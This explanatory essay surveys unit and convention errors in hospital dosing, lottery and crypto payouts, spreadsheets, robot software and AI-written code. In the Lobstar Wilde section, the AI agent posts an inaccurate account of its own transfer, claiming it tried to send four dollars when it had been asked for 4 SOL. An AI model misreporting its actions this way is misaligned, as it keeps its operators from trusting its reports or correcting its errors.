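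A similar error nearly reached a 2-year-old in 2019. Patient Safety Solutions' *Parenteral Nutrition Safety Issues* (2020) summarises ISMP's account. A doctor who wanted 700 mcg of zinc entered 700 in an electronic template that used milligrams, and the software gave no dose warning. The doctor could not change the unit to micrograms, so the only correct entry was 0.7. According to MDLinx's *Top 10 medication errors and hazards, according to medication safety group*, the overdose would have been fatal, but the child did not receive it.

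Software could easily have detected an error this large. If the child weighed 12 kg, the intended dose was about 58 mcg/kg and the entered dose was about 58,000 mcg/kg. ISMP suggested blocking any dose above 250 mcg/kg in children's nutrition orders.

### Defaults and the checks that follow them

In San Francisco and in the 2019 case, the doctor typed the right number into a field whose unit the software had already set. In Las Vegas the pharmacist chose the unit herself, so bad defaults don't explain all of these errors. In each case the number was the one the prescriber intended, so checking only the number would not have caught the error.

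Once the wrong order was in the system, later steps relied on it. The San Francisco robot supplied what the order specified, and the barcode scan checked the packet against the same order. In Las Vegas, the compounding machine measured out the amount of zinc the pharmacist had entered. More machines of this kind would have made the patient more certain to receive the wrong dose. They catch other mistakes, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug, because the packet then doesn't match the order.

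A better default unit helps, but it can also cause a new mismatch. If UCSF had set every Septra field to milligrams, a doctor who typed 5, meaning 5 mg per kilogram, would have ordered 5 mg for this boy, about a thirtieth of a tablet. A pharmacist would probably query a fraction that small, but might be less likely to notice the same dose as a liquid. The default is easier to choose for the zinc template because children's zinc doses are so small. ISMP wants the template to default to micrograms and to use the same unit as the compounding machine.

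Dosing errors can still occur when the two systems use the same units but measure the dose against different quantities, such as body weight or time. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2012 case in which staff confused orders per kilogram with orders per day. The patient received a solution made dangerously dilute by an unusually large amount of sterile water.

Defaults for other parts of an order cause similar errors. After an error with phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, one hospital changed the default frequency from three times a day to once a day. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* reports that the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found that default values contributed to wrong doses, wrong times and orders that stopped automatically.

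### Liquid medicines and two-ingredient drugs

A mismatch can also enter the record before anyone orders a drug. Parents often know how many millilitres of a liquid medicine their child takes, but not its strength. Eaton and Yarbrough, in *Abx Dosing Errors*, describe staff at Children's of Alabama entering such doses in milligrams, which in some cases led to tenfold overdoses.

The direction and size of the error depend on the liquid's concentration. When a child's dose in millilitres is recorded as the same number of milligrams, the recorded dose equals the true dose divided by the concentration in milligrams per millilitre. For a liquid with 0.1 mg per millilitre, the recorded dose is ten times the true one. Septra liquid has 8 mg of trimethoprim per millilitre, so the same mistake makes the recorded dose an eighth of the true one. A nurse who had learned to look for tenfold overdoses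 could easily miss an underdose from the same cause.

Septra can also be misdosed because it contains two drugs, with 8 mg of trimethoprim and 40 mg of sulfamethoxazole in each millilitre of the liquid. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Cautionary tale* (2009) describes a child's prescription for 145 mg of the trimethoprim component. The correct volume was 145 ÷ 8, or about 18 ml, but the pharmacy that filled the prescription divided by 40 and got under 4 ml. A second pharmacy made the same mistake. The child received a fifth of the intended dose.

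The prescription stated both the unit and the ingredient, so the doctor had left nothing out. The two pharmacies' agreement was no evidence that the volume was right, because both calculations started from the same wrong convention. The two fuel checks on the Air Canada flight had the same flaw.

### Who asked a question

The unit mismatch in the San Francisco overdose arose when the resident changed her first order after the pharmacist queried it. Nobody queried the far larger error in the second order. The pharmacist had apparently named the unit when requesting the change, since the request was for 160 mg. The resident knew which unit she wanted but didn't check it against the one on the screen.

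The nurse might have prevented the overdose by asking about the dose, depending on whom she asked. The head nurse could have opened the same record and seen the same 39-tablet dose, but the resident knew she had meant to order one tablet's worth. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet that a worried nurse would once have tapped the doctor on the shoulder, but now the doctor may be typing two floors away.

Social pressure can also keep people from asking. Skeptical Scalpel reports that the hospital's own analysis listed a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. Wachter wants a "stop the line" culture, in which anyone who is unsure can halt the process without being punished. The phrase comes from manufacturing, where a worker can stop an assembly line. Such a culture would not have helped the three Las Vegas pharmacists, because they did not notice anything wrong.

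In another case on AHRQ PSNet, a mother called to report that her toddler's recorded weight was wrong. The error had doubled the child's dose. The pharmacy probably received the same weight from the ordering system, so recalculating the dose there would have produced the same wrong dose. The mother could catch the mistake because she knew the child's weight independently of the hospital's records.

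### AI scribes and prescribing agents

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor* (2026), the physician Euan Ashley describes his first clinic using one. The draft included something useful he had forgotten, but also listed a drug the patient wasn't taking. The writing was so fluent that he had read three words past the mistake before he noticed it. Wachter replied that a doctor would find it harder to notice such a mistake in the fiftieth note, after 49 correct ones.

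Ashley's anecdote is about a wrong drug, so it doesn't show how often scribes confuse units. But a wrong unit would be harder to spot in the same note, because "50 mg" and "50 mcg" differ by one letter, and the drug name and the number would both look familiar to the doctor. If the doctor approved a note that said "mg" instead of "mcg", another program preparing a prescription from it could copy the dose exactly and still order 1,000 times too much.

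An agent that places orders itself could make the San Francisco resident's mistake. For example, it might receive a message asking for 160 mg, enter 160 in the dose field, and get back a confirmation for 38.5 tablets. Checking only that the order went through would not reveal the error, just as the nurse's scan did not. The agent could catch it by converting the tablets back to milligrams and comparing the total, 6,160 mg, with the 160 mg requested.

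Wachter has few ideas for keeping doctors vigilant. One is to insert deliberate errors into notes, as airport security staff are occasionally shown test images of weapons, though a hospital would have to make sure none of the errors reached a patient. In the long run he expects a second AI to check the first. If the second system reads only the finished note, it can catch a dose that is implausible for the drug, but not one that is wrong and still within the normal range. To catch that, it would need evidence the first system had not written, such as the recording of the consultation or the patient's earlier prescriptions.

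## Payment incidents of 2025 and 2026, with and without AI

A payment system that applies the wrong unit can repeat the error for every customer on a list. In June 2025 a Norwegian lottery notified about 47,000 people that they had won 10,000 times their real prize, and in February 2026 a South Korean exchange credited customers with bitcoin instead of Korean won. The published accounts of both incidents attribute them to people and procedures and don't mention AI.

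Two more incidents in February 2026 did involve AI. The unit error at the lending service Moonwell is well documented, but AI's part in it is not. An agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $440,000 on paper, but probably not because of a unit error.

### Norsk Tipping's conversion in the wrong direction

The state-owned company Norsk Tipping runs the Norwegian side of Eurojackpot, a lottery drawn in Germany. The fullest account of its error is the Norwegian gambling regulator's decision to fine the company, *Vedtak om ilegging av overtredelsesgebyr* (Lotteri- og stiftelsestilsynet, 2025).

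The lottery's organisers had changed how prize amounts are sent from Germany to Norway. The amounts now arrive in euro cents, and Norsk Tipping's software converts them first to euros and then to kroner. The code for these conversions was scattered around the program, so in March 2025 the company rewrote it in one place. The new formula multiplied the cents by 100 instead of dividing them by 100. Norsk Tipping ran various tests of the new arrangement between September 2024 and June 2025, but no test after the rewrite caught the mistake. The draw on Friday 27 June was the first to use the new code.

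A prize of €10 arrives as 1,000 cents. Dividing by 100 correctly gives €10, while multiplying by 100 gives €100,000, which is 10,000 times too much. Skipping the conversion would have made the prizes only 100 times too high, so the factor of 10,000 shows that the code converted the amounts the wrong way. Whoever wrote the formula knew that cents needed converting, so a clearer label on the incoming amounts might not have helped.

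Just over 47,000 winners saw inflated prizes on their account pages, and about 30,000 of them also got a text message or phone notification. The smallest prize shown was 1,261,740 kroner, for a ticket that had actually won 125. Dividing the displayed prize by 10,000 gives 126.17, so the company presumably rounds prizes down. One winner told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that he had wondered whether it was finally his turn, according to SCMP's *47,000 ‘winning’ lottery tickets in Norway*.

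The total was far less plausible than any single prize, since lotteries often pay out millions. If 47,000 people had each won at least 1.26 million kroner, the company would have owed them more than 59 billion. Its turnover in 2024, after prizes, was 10.2 billion. The regulator struggled to understand why no safeguard had stopped amounts so far from normal, and said the company had to leave time for real checks before publishing.

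Norsk Tipping took the figures down after 35 minutes and posted the correct ones at about 02:20. According to the company's *Vi er lei oss over å ha skuffet så mange* (2025), it had paid most prizes by around 04:30, and no customer received a wrong amount. The chief executive soon stepped down. In October the regulator fined the company 10 million kroner, about 0.1 percent of turnover. It was the company's third fine in little more than a year for breaking the same section of the gambling law.

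The company at first blamed a "manual coding error", Guy and Pettersson (2025) reported for CNN in *Thousands of Norwegians mistakenly told they’d won life-changing sums in lottery error*. A week after the draw, its chair and acting chief executive, Brustad and Strand (2025), wrote in *Knuste drømmer og dyrekjøpt lærdom* that it was wrong to blame human error, because the company was responsible for having routines that prevent such consequences, and those routines had failed.

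### Bithumb's bitcoin payout

On 6 February 2026 Bithumb, one of South Korea's two largest cryptocurrency exchanges, was paying out small cash prizes from a promotion. An employee entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won. Customers' accounts received a total of 620,000 bitcoin, worth around 60 trillion won (roughly $40 billion), instead of the intended 620,000 won (about $400).

As in the Las Vegas pharmacy, the software had a place for the unit and a person entered the wrong one. The pharmacist's error had a fixed factor of 1,000, but the factor here was the price of a bitcoin, which was about 98 million won that evening and different by the next day, so checking for a constant factor would not have identified the error afterwards.

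Sources disagree about how many people received the bitcoin. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* gives 249. *Bithumb's Payout Error* (Miller, 2026) says Bithumb meant to pay 249 customers but credited 695. Digital Today reports that 249 people received 2,000 bitcoin each, which adds up to only 498,000 of the 620,000 total. Dividing the total among 249 people gives an average of about 2,490, which is possible if most won 2,000 and a few won more. Dividing it among 695 gives about 890, less than the 2,000 that Digital Today reports, so 249 looks more likely.

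Bithumb credited 620,000 bitcoin, over 14 times what it held. According to the latest figures available at the time, it had 42,619 bitcoin that belonged to customers and 175 of its own. It could credit more than it held because an exchange of this kind records trades in its own database and moves coins on the blockchain only when someone withdraws. The Asia Business Daily reports that the software did not block payouts larger than the exchange's holdings and that a single approval was enough to release them.

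Some recipients began selling at once. Within about half an hour the price of bitcoin on Bithumb had fallen about 17 percent, to 81 million won. Bithumb reversed 99.7 percent of the credits the same day, which was possible because most of the coins existed only as entries in its database. Customers had already sold the other 1,788 bitcoin, which the exchange covered with its own assets. Three days later 125 bitcoin were still missing, and in April Bithumb took legal steps to recover the last seven. It promised to pay customers who had sold at the low price the full difference plus 10 percent. Compensation came to about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

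The same mistake had already happened in South Korea in 2018, when an employee of the broker Samsung Securities entered a dividend for colleagues as 1,000 shares, instead of 1,000 won, for each share they held. The firm credited staff with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist, and some employees sold theirs.

The authorities set up an emergency unit within two days and ordered inspections of every exchange. The regulator also announced plans to make exchanges strictly liable for losses caused by their data-processing errors (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts*, 2026). Inspectors found that, of the country's five main exchanges, three compared their books with their actual holdings only once a day, four had no automatic check that payouts matched the payout plan, and four released payouts on one person's approval (채, *하루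 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, 2026).

The regulator decided to require exchanges to compare their books with their holdings every five minutes. This might have exposed Bithumb's payout before the price reached its low, though it would not have prevented the payout. Another new rule addresses the unit error itself by requiring software to automatically reject a payout if its unit or total differs from the plan. If someone else had written a plan in won, the software could have compared the employee's entry with it. Bithumb's penalty was still undecided in mid-September. According to 홍 (2026), in *FIU 제재심 멈췄다…가상자산 거래소 '사업자 갱신' 해 넘기나*, the committee responsible had postponed its meetings, possibly until 2027.

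### Moonwell and the missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on blockchains. A borrower deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth about the same amount, which is called liquidation. Bots constantly look for loans to liquidate. Moonwell gets the value of each coin from oracles, which are programs that supply prices to a blockchain.

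One of the coins it accepts is cbETH, which represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Because of those rewards, one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether. To get its price in dollars, a program has to multiply two numbers:

dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

With ether at about $1,960, the dollar price of cbETH was 1.12 × 1,960, or roughly $2,200. On 15 February 2026 Moonwell switched to new oracles, and the one for cbETH failed to multiply by ether's dollar price. It supplied 1.12, the price in ether, and the lending program treated it as $1.12, which was too low by a factor of about 1,960.

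According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, bots began liquidating loans in the same block (batch of transactions) in which the change took effect. Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000.

1. Before the change, collateral worth $2,200 covers the loan.
2. The oracle reports $1.12, so the loan now appears to be almost entirely unsecured.
3. A bot repays about a dollar of the loan and takes the cbETH.
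4. The borrower has lost a coin worth $2,200. About $999 of the loan is still unpaid, and nothing secures it.

Bots took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million on the market but only about $1,230 at the price the oracle reported. Other users exploited the pricing error by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH at $1.12 each. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt (unpaid loans not covered by collateral), of which $1.03 million was in cbETH.

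That figure excludes the borrowers' losses. About 181 borrowers had net losses totaling $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026).

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH almost to zero. The liquidations continued because only a new oracle could stop them. Replacing the oracle required a vote of Moonwell's token holders and a waiting period, which together took five days and which nobody could skip. Norsk Tipping needed 35 minutes to take down its wrong numbers, and Bithumb could reverse most of its credits the same evening. Moonwell found its error faster than either company but had no quick way to correct it.

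The change passed several reviews before it went live. Copilot, an automated reviewer, examined all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and 99.1 percent of the votes cast were in favour. One of the tests checked whether the reported price was above zero, so the incorrect price of 1.12 passed. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes the developer Mikko Ohtamaa, who pointed out that no test checked whether the price was sensible. Comparing the new oracle's price with the market price would have revealed the error before anyone voted.

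### What the co-author line establishes

The record of the code change included the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", which names a model from the AI company Anthropic. Pashov, who audits blockchain programs, pointed out the line. ForkLog reported that he linked the loss to "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write code without reviewing it closely. Headlines about AI-written code followed.

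The line shows that Claude took part in the change, but not who wrote the faulty price setting. Rekt lists Claude's contributions: a fix to the handling of one number type, a way to avoid installing the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused line, and the test that the price is above zero. None of these is the price setting that lacked the multiplication, so Rekt's conclusion that "the AI made the error" goes beyond its list. The list supports only the weaker claim that Claude worked on the same change and did not flag the problem. Copilot and the human reviewers did not flag it either. What the developer asked Claude to do also matters, because a model told to tidy up a test has less reason to look at prices than one told to review the whole change.

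Ohtamaa later gave the change to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why it made the ether rate wrong. The prompt revealed that there was an error and roughly where it was, so even a perfect answer would not show that Claude would have found the problem in an ordinary review.

Pashov later softened his criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and he faulted the project for testing too little. That is a reasonable correction, but the mistake may still have come from an AI model even if a person could have made it.

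AI could also have contributed indirectly, by increasing the amount of code that people have to review. Protos notes that the developer's public profile showed more than 1,000 code changes in the previous week. Few people could check that much work carefully. But the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on this change, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Wrong oracle prices had cost Moonwell $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November, before anyone mentioned AI. Rekt attributes two of the three failures to the same missing multiplication by the price of ether, but the November numbers don't fit. Leaving out the multiplication would have made the price far too low, whereas Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that the oracle valued a single coin at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion.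 Protos traces the November error to the theft of $129 million from another service the day before, which disturbed the market that the oracle relied on.

### Lobstar Wilde and the decimal point

Lobstar Wilde was an agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran as an experiment. He built it with the OpenClaw agent framework and gave it a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in its honour and sent the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money online.

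In February 2026 a user asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens, worth about $440,000 on paper. The recipient sold them within fifteen minutes for about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The price was probably that low because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once.

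On 23 February, Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reported that observers thought a decimal or interface error likely. The next day, BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) claimed that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, and that a decimal error in OpenClaw had turned them into 52.4 million. If so, the amount was wrong by a factor of exactly 1,000, as happens when the decimal point in 1.500 is read as a thousands separator.

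Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gave a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He wrote that the fault began with a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed.

1. The provider rejected every message in the conversation because of the long name, and the agent stopped working.
2. OpenClaw normally has the agent save important facts to a file when a conversation gets too long. Here the conversation crashed before that could happen.
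3. Pash started a new session. The agent still had its files, but none of them mentioned the 52 million tokens it had been given.
4. It read its old messages and learned from them that it bought tokens for beggars, but not how many it already owned.
5. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, saw 52 million and took this to be the purchase. It sent all of it.

In this account, the agent mistook the balance of the whole wallet for the amount of the latest purchase. The balance was correct and in the right unit, and the agent read the number correctly.

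The amount that left the wallet supports Pash's version, because it was the agent's whole holding. An agent that mistakes its balance for its purchase will always send the whole balance, whereas a decimal error that multiplied the intended amount by 1,000 would match the balance only by a strange coincidence. The figure of 52,439 is also doubtful. At Whale Alert's valuation a token was worth about 0.84 cents, so $320 would have bought about 38,000. The price was moving quickly, which may explain the gap. But 52,439 also looks like the amount sent divided by 1,000, so somebody may have calculated it from the decimal explanation and then offered it as evidence for that explanation.

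Pash is the only source for what the agent had in its memory, and he had an interest in how people saw the experiment. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The agent's own explanation doesn't help, because it posted that it had been trying to send the man four dollars, but he had asked for 4 SOL.

The decimal story probably spread because the transfer was far too large, the amounts were in an unfamiliar token, and people know that software misplaces decimal points. Any two numbers differ by some factor, and a round one such as 1,000 looks like proof of a decimal error. It is weaker evidence than the factor of 4.45 in the Mars probe's case, and here one of the two numbers was in doubt.

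The two explanations also suggest different fixes. Labelling amounts more clearly might prevent a decimal error but would not have helped with a forgotten gift. Checking the balance before and after the purchase would have shown that the agent had bought only a tiny fraction of the tokens it held. A dollar cap on each outgoing gift would have stopped the transfer under either explanation.

### AI's share in the cause

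In the Lobstar Wilde incident, the agent's role is clear because it chose the amount and made the transfer itself. It is harder to say whether a better model would have avoided the error. Pash blames how OpenClaw stores memories, and a person who had forgotten the gift might have misread the balance too. But a careful person might have wondered how $300 had bought 52 million tokens when earlier gifts of similar value had involved far fewer.

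Public evidence shows that an AI took part in the Moonwell case, but not whether it caused the error. The history of the faulty setting could show who entered it and when, and the developer's conversation with Claude could show whether the model proposed the setting or merely left it unchanged. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* classifies the case as an AI incident because Claude was involved in developing the code, though it concedes that a human could have created the flaw. An AI system wrote both the summary and the reasoning. A count of such entries would include incidents that AI was involved in but may not have caused.

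Cases without AI are also hard to count. The Moonwell change lists Claude as a co-author, but nothing requires programmers to record every tool they use. The Norwegian regulator wrote that someone acting for Norsk Tipping had changed the conversion code, but did not say whether that person had help from an AI. The lottery's error is therefore classed as human only because AI was not mentioned.

Calling an incident "AI error", like calling it "human error", identifies who or what made the mistake but doesn't explain why nothing stopped it. Norsk Tipping's leaders admitted this weakness in "human error". Korean officials looked beyond the employee's mistake and found that several exchanges lacked controls, and Pashov eventually blamed Moonwell's tests. These findings hold whether a person or a model made the first mistake.

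Like the accident reports, these cases don't show how common unit errors are, so they can't show whether AI makes them more or less frequent. Press coverage also biases the sample, because losses linked to AI get more attention than other losses.

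## Counts of convention errors in hospitals, spreadsheets and code

Measuring how often convention errors happen requires checking a whole set of prescriptions, files or programs, including those without errors. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for genetics spreadsheets, where about three papers in ten contain an error. Studies of medicine and of AI-written code mostly count unit errors together with other mistakes, so a rate for units alone is harder to get.

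### Hospital orders and incident reports

The zinc overdose in Las Vegas involved parenteral nutrition. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* (2017), Hermanspann, Schoberer and colleagues counted errors in 3,012 parenteral nutrition orders at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. A pharmacist checked every order before anyone mixed the solution, and counted an error when the doctor had unintentionally departed from the guidelines, with a 5 percent tolerance for doses and concentrations. The pharmacist found 118 errors, or 3.9 per 100 orders.

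None of the study's seven categories covers unit errors. Most of the errors (77) were calcium solutions too concentrated for a small vein. The hospital had lowered its limit from 0.6 to 0.4 percent in 2009, and the researchers suspect that some doctors were still using the old limit.

A wrong unit would probably have been counted under "dosage". The largest of the 14 errors in that category was off by 43 percent, so none was a thousandfold mix-up of milligrams and micrograms. A rounding fault in the ordering software caused eight of them. The closest thing to a convention error was choosing the wrong stock solution, which happened six times. In five of these orders, the doctor asked for the right amount of glucose but selected a 5 percent solution instead of the pharmacy's standard 50 percent.

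The study found no thousandfold errors in 3,012 orders, but they could still happen. If they occurred once in every 1,000 orders, a sample of this size would contain none about 5 percent of the time. The study also covers only prescribing errors that one pharmacist caught, so it would not have counted the Las Vegas error, which a pharmacist made while entering a correct order.

Hospitals also collect incident reports, including cases where someone recorded a child's weight in pounds as kilograms. Like accident reports, these can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the weights that staff recorded correctly. Studies that do count total cases or orders report very different rates. Hermanspann and colleagues cite one that found errors in 0.27 percent of cases across the whole process, from prescribing to giving the solution, and another that found prescribing errors alone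 in 14.5 percent of orders. Much of that gap probably comes from how researchers defined an error and how hard they looked for them.

### Teaspoons and millilitres

Experiments with parents isolate the effect of units better. Instructions for children's liquid medicine may give doses in millilitres, teaspoons (5 ml) or tablespoons (15 ml), and a parent who reads "teaspoon" may use a kitchen spoon of a different size.

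Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Unit of Measurement Used and Parent Medication Dosing Errors*, studied 287 parents whose children had been prescribed a liquid medicine. They counted a measured dose as an error if it was more than 20 percent away from the right amount. Of the parents who used teaspoons or tablespoons as their unit, 42.5 percent mismeasured the dose they meant to give, compared with 27.6 percent of those who used only millilitres. The study did not assign units at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

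In a later randomised experiment, *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools* (2016), the same group had 2,110 parents each measure nine doses with different tools. Of these parents, 84.4 percent got at least one dose wrong by more than 20 percent. Very little of this was due to units. Pairing a teaspoon label with a tool marked in both units multiplied the odds of an error by 1.2, compared with using only millilitres on both. Using a cup instead of a syringe multiplied them by 4.6. Most of these parents were bad at measuring small volumes, so the 84.4 percent is not a rate of unit confusion.

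### Gene names that become dates

Some abbreviated gene names look like dates. If someone types SEPT2, short for Septin 2, into Excel, the program changes it to 2 September without warning. This is a mismatch in the default category.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, examined the spreadsheets attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Their program treated a column as a gene list if at least five of its first 20 rows held known gene names, then searched the column for dates and for numbers such as 2.31E+13, to which Excel converts the identifier 2310009E13. The researchers opened every suspect file to check it. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 percent) had errors. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the gene, so readers could not recover the original name.

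*Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9 percent, which was a higher rate than before. The yearly rate stayed between 28 and 33 percent from 2014 to 2020, so the increase doesn't mean that geneticists had become more careless. The follow-up covered many more journals, and its program detected a kind of error that the earlier one had missed. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so SEPT2 typed in 2016 turns into 42615 if someone later formats the column as plain numbers. About 16 percent of the affected files that the team examined for error type had numbers like this.

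Both rates are shares of papers, not of gene names. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded about 7 million gene names from many species into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them, roughly one in 4,500. Many papers still have errors because gene lists are long and a single converted name puts a paper in the count. The surveys missed some errors, since the programs searched only vertical lists and the follow-up covered only open-access papers. Neither survey measured how often a converted name changed a paper's conclusions.

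The gene names at risk depend on the locale. The follow-up found the human gene AGO2 stored as August 2002, probably because August is *agosto* in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. MEI1 had become a date in May, which is *mei* in Dutch, and TAMM41 had become January 1941, apparently because January is *tammikuu* in Finnish. A gene list that a geneticist in London had tested and found safe could still be damaged by a colleague's copy of Excel in Helsinki.

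Some of the stranger cases look like two mismatches in one cell. In one paper, the SEPT and MARCH genes had turned into dates in August and February, a month too early. Abeysooriya and colleagues don't explain the shift, but Excel's second date system, which counts days from 1904 and was once standard on Macs, could. Dates copied from a file that uses this system into an ordinary one come out four years and a day too early. SEP15, read as 1 September 2015, would become 31 August 2011, which matches the "Aug-11" in the spreadsheet. The same shift would explain why a protein called jun-1 appeared as 31 May, though the researchers guessed that Excel had calculated "June minus 1".

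In 2020 the committee that names human genes began renaming the affected genes instead of waiting for the software to change. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The new names protect the worst-affected human genes in English-language spreadsheets, but they don't protect AGO2 in Italian ones, or genes in the many other species that kept the old names. Papers also keep using old names for years. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool for repairing these files, reports that 50 to 100 articles a month still had the errors in 2022.

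Switching spreadsheet programs has not reliably prevented these errors either. Ziemann and colleagues found in 2016 that LibreOffice converted gene names and Google Sheets did not. In the 2021 follow-up, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not.

### Units in robot software

Many robot programs use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a shared set of software libraries with standard messages. The documentation for a ROS message specifies the unit of each field, such as metres for a position. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, built a program that uses these specifications to work out the units of variables. It then flags code that mixes dimensions, such as adding metres to metres per second.

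The tool found inconsistencies in 11 percent of 213 open-source systems with over 900,000 lines of code, and 87 percent of its high-confidence warnings were correct. In a larger collection of 3,484 projects, it flagged 6 percent.

These figures miss some errors because the tool can't work out the unit of a variable that never touches a ROS message, and a bare number typed into the code has no unit. Checking dimensions also can't catch an error like the one that caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, since pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse.

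The counts can also overstate the number of bugs, because not every inconsistency is a bug. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, checked 180 warnings from a related tool by hand and found that only a minority were ordinary programming errors. In many cases the programmer had mixed the units on purpose. For example, programs for robots with two driven wheels often calculate each wheel's speed by adding or subtracting the robot's forward speed and its turning rate. This breaks the rules of dimensional analysis, but it is standard practice and the robot drives properly.

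Some of the intentional cases could still cause trouble later. A robot on a flat floor doesn't need the height field in a position message, so some programmers store the robot's heading there. This works as long as everyone on the project knows about it. But a programmer who joins later might read the field as a height, and the heading in radians may well look like a reasonable number of metres.

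Measurements in the same units can still have different starting points or directions. A robot's camera might measure distances from its own lens while the arm measures them from the base, so "0.5 metres along x" means two different places. *PHYSFRAME* (2021), which describes a tool that checks code for such mismatches, reports 154 confirmed inconsistencies. The tool flagged more than 55 percent of the projects examined. That rate isn't comparable with the 11 percent for units, because it includes breaches of naming rules that make code harder to reuse but may never cause a robot to move incorrectly.

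### Unit errors in AI-written code

The clearest count of unit errors in AI-written code comes from chemical engineering. In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to turn descriptions of chemical reactors into simulation code written in Modelica. They varied the units in the descriptions at random, so the models often had to convert them, for example from calories to joules. The researchers then counted the errors by hand in 26 programs from each model.

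| Model | Wrong conversions | Clashing units in equations | All other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 112 | 14 | 267 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on similar tasks | 41 | 0 | 114 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 63 | 76 |

GPT-4o made 113 unit errors, more than four per program and 60 percent of all its errors. It usually wrote out its conversion factors but did not apply them consistently. The test was designed to provoke this kind of mistake, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday programming. On four other reactor tasks, GPT-4o made only six unit errors, or 1.5 per program. These results are also for a model from 2024.

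Newer models still made unit errors in a 2026 test, but the researchers did not count them separately. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, had eight models write 240 scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The hardest task was to simulate one piece of metal hitting another at 2 km per second. Only one of the 80 scripts for this task was fully correct, and it did not come from any of the three models released in 2026.

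Scripts repeatedly got the speed of the impact wrong, though many of these failures had nothing to do with units. LAMMPS has several sets of units, and the one the task called for measures speed in ångströms per picosecond (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The correct value was 20. Many scripts had 2000, the speed in metres per second, which LAMMPS would treat as 200 km per second.

When Holbrook and colleagues gave two models a tool for checking their scripts, five of the six scripts were correct. In the sixth, the model multiplied by the atomic spacing one time too many, which made the simulated block 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed every automatic check, but a human expert found the error.

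*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) logs 15 problems in cosmology software that an AI agent wrote over 57 sessions. The agent fixed ten without help by comparing its results with reference values. A physicist sped up the repair of two others, including a stray factor of h³. Cosmologists often give distances in units that contain h, a number of about 0.7 that stands for the expansion rate of the universe, so a volume can be wrong by a factor of h³, or about one third. The agent's test couldn't detect this error because it compared the shapes of curves, and multiplying a whole curve by a constant doesn't change its shape. The physicist noticed that the size was wrong.

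Unit errors are almost absent from a general survey of mistakes in AI-written code. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) draws on 230 code changes in which programmers fixed something they blamed on an AI, 453 exchanges in which a programmer or the AI pointed out a mistake, and interviews with 20 users. It sorts the problems into 87 types, none of them for units. The type with the closest name, "I/O format mismatch", has nine examples.

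Other types may contain convention errors under a different name. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote code meant to respond to the Caps Lock key, which it identified by the number 20. Windows uses 20 for Caps Lock, but in the library the code used, 20 is the letter T. Tufano and colleagues describe this as a wrong parameter and suggest that the model may have mixed the conventions of different libraries.

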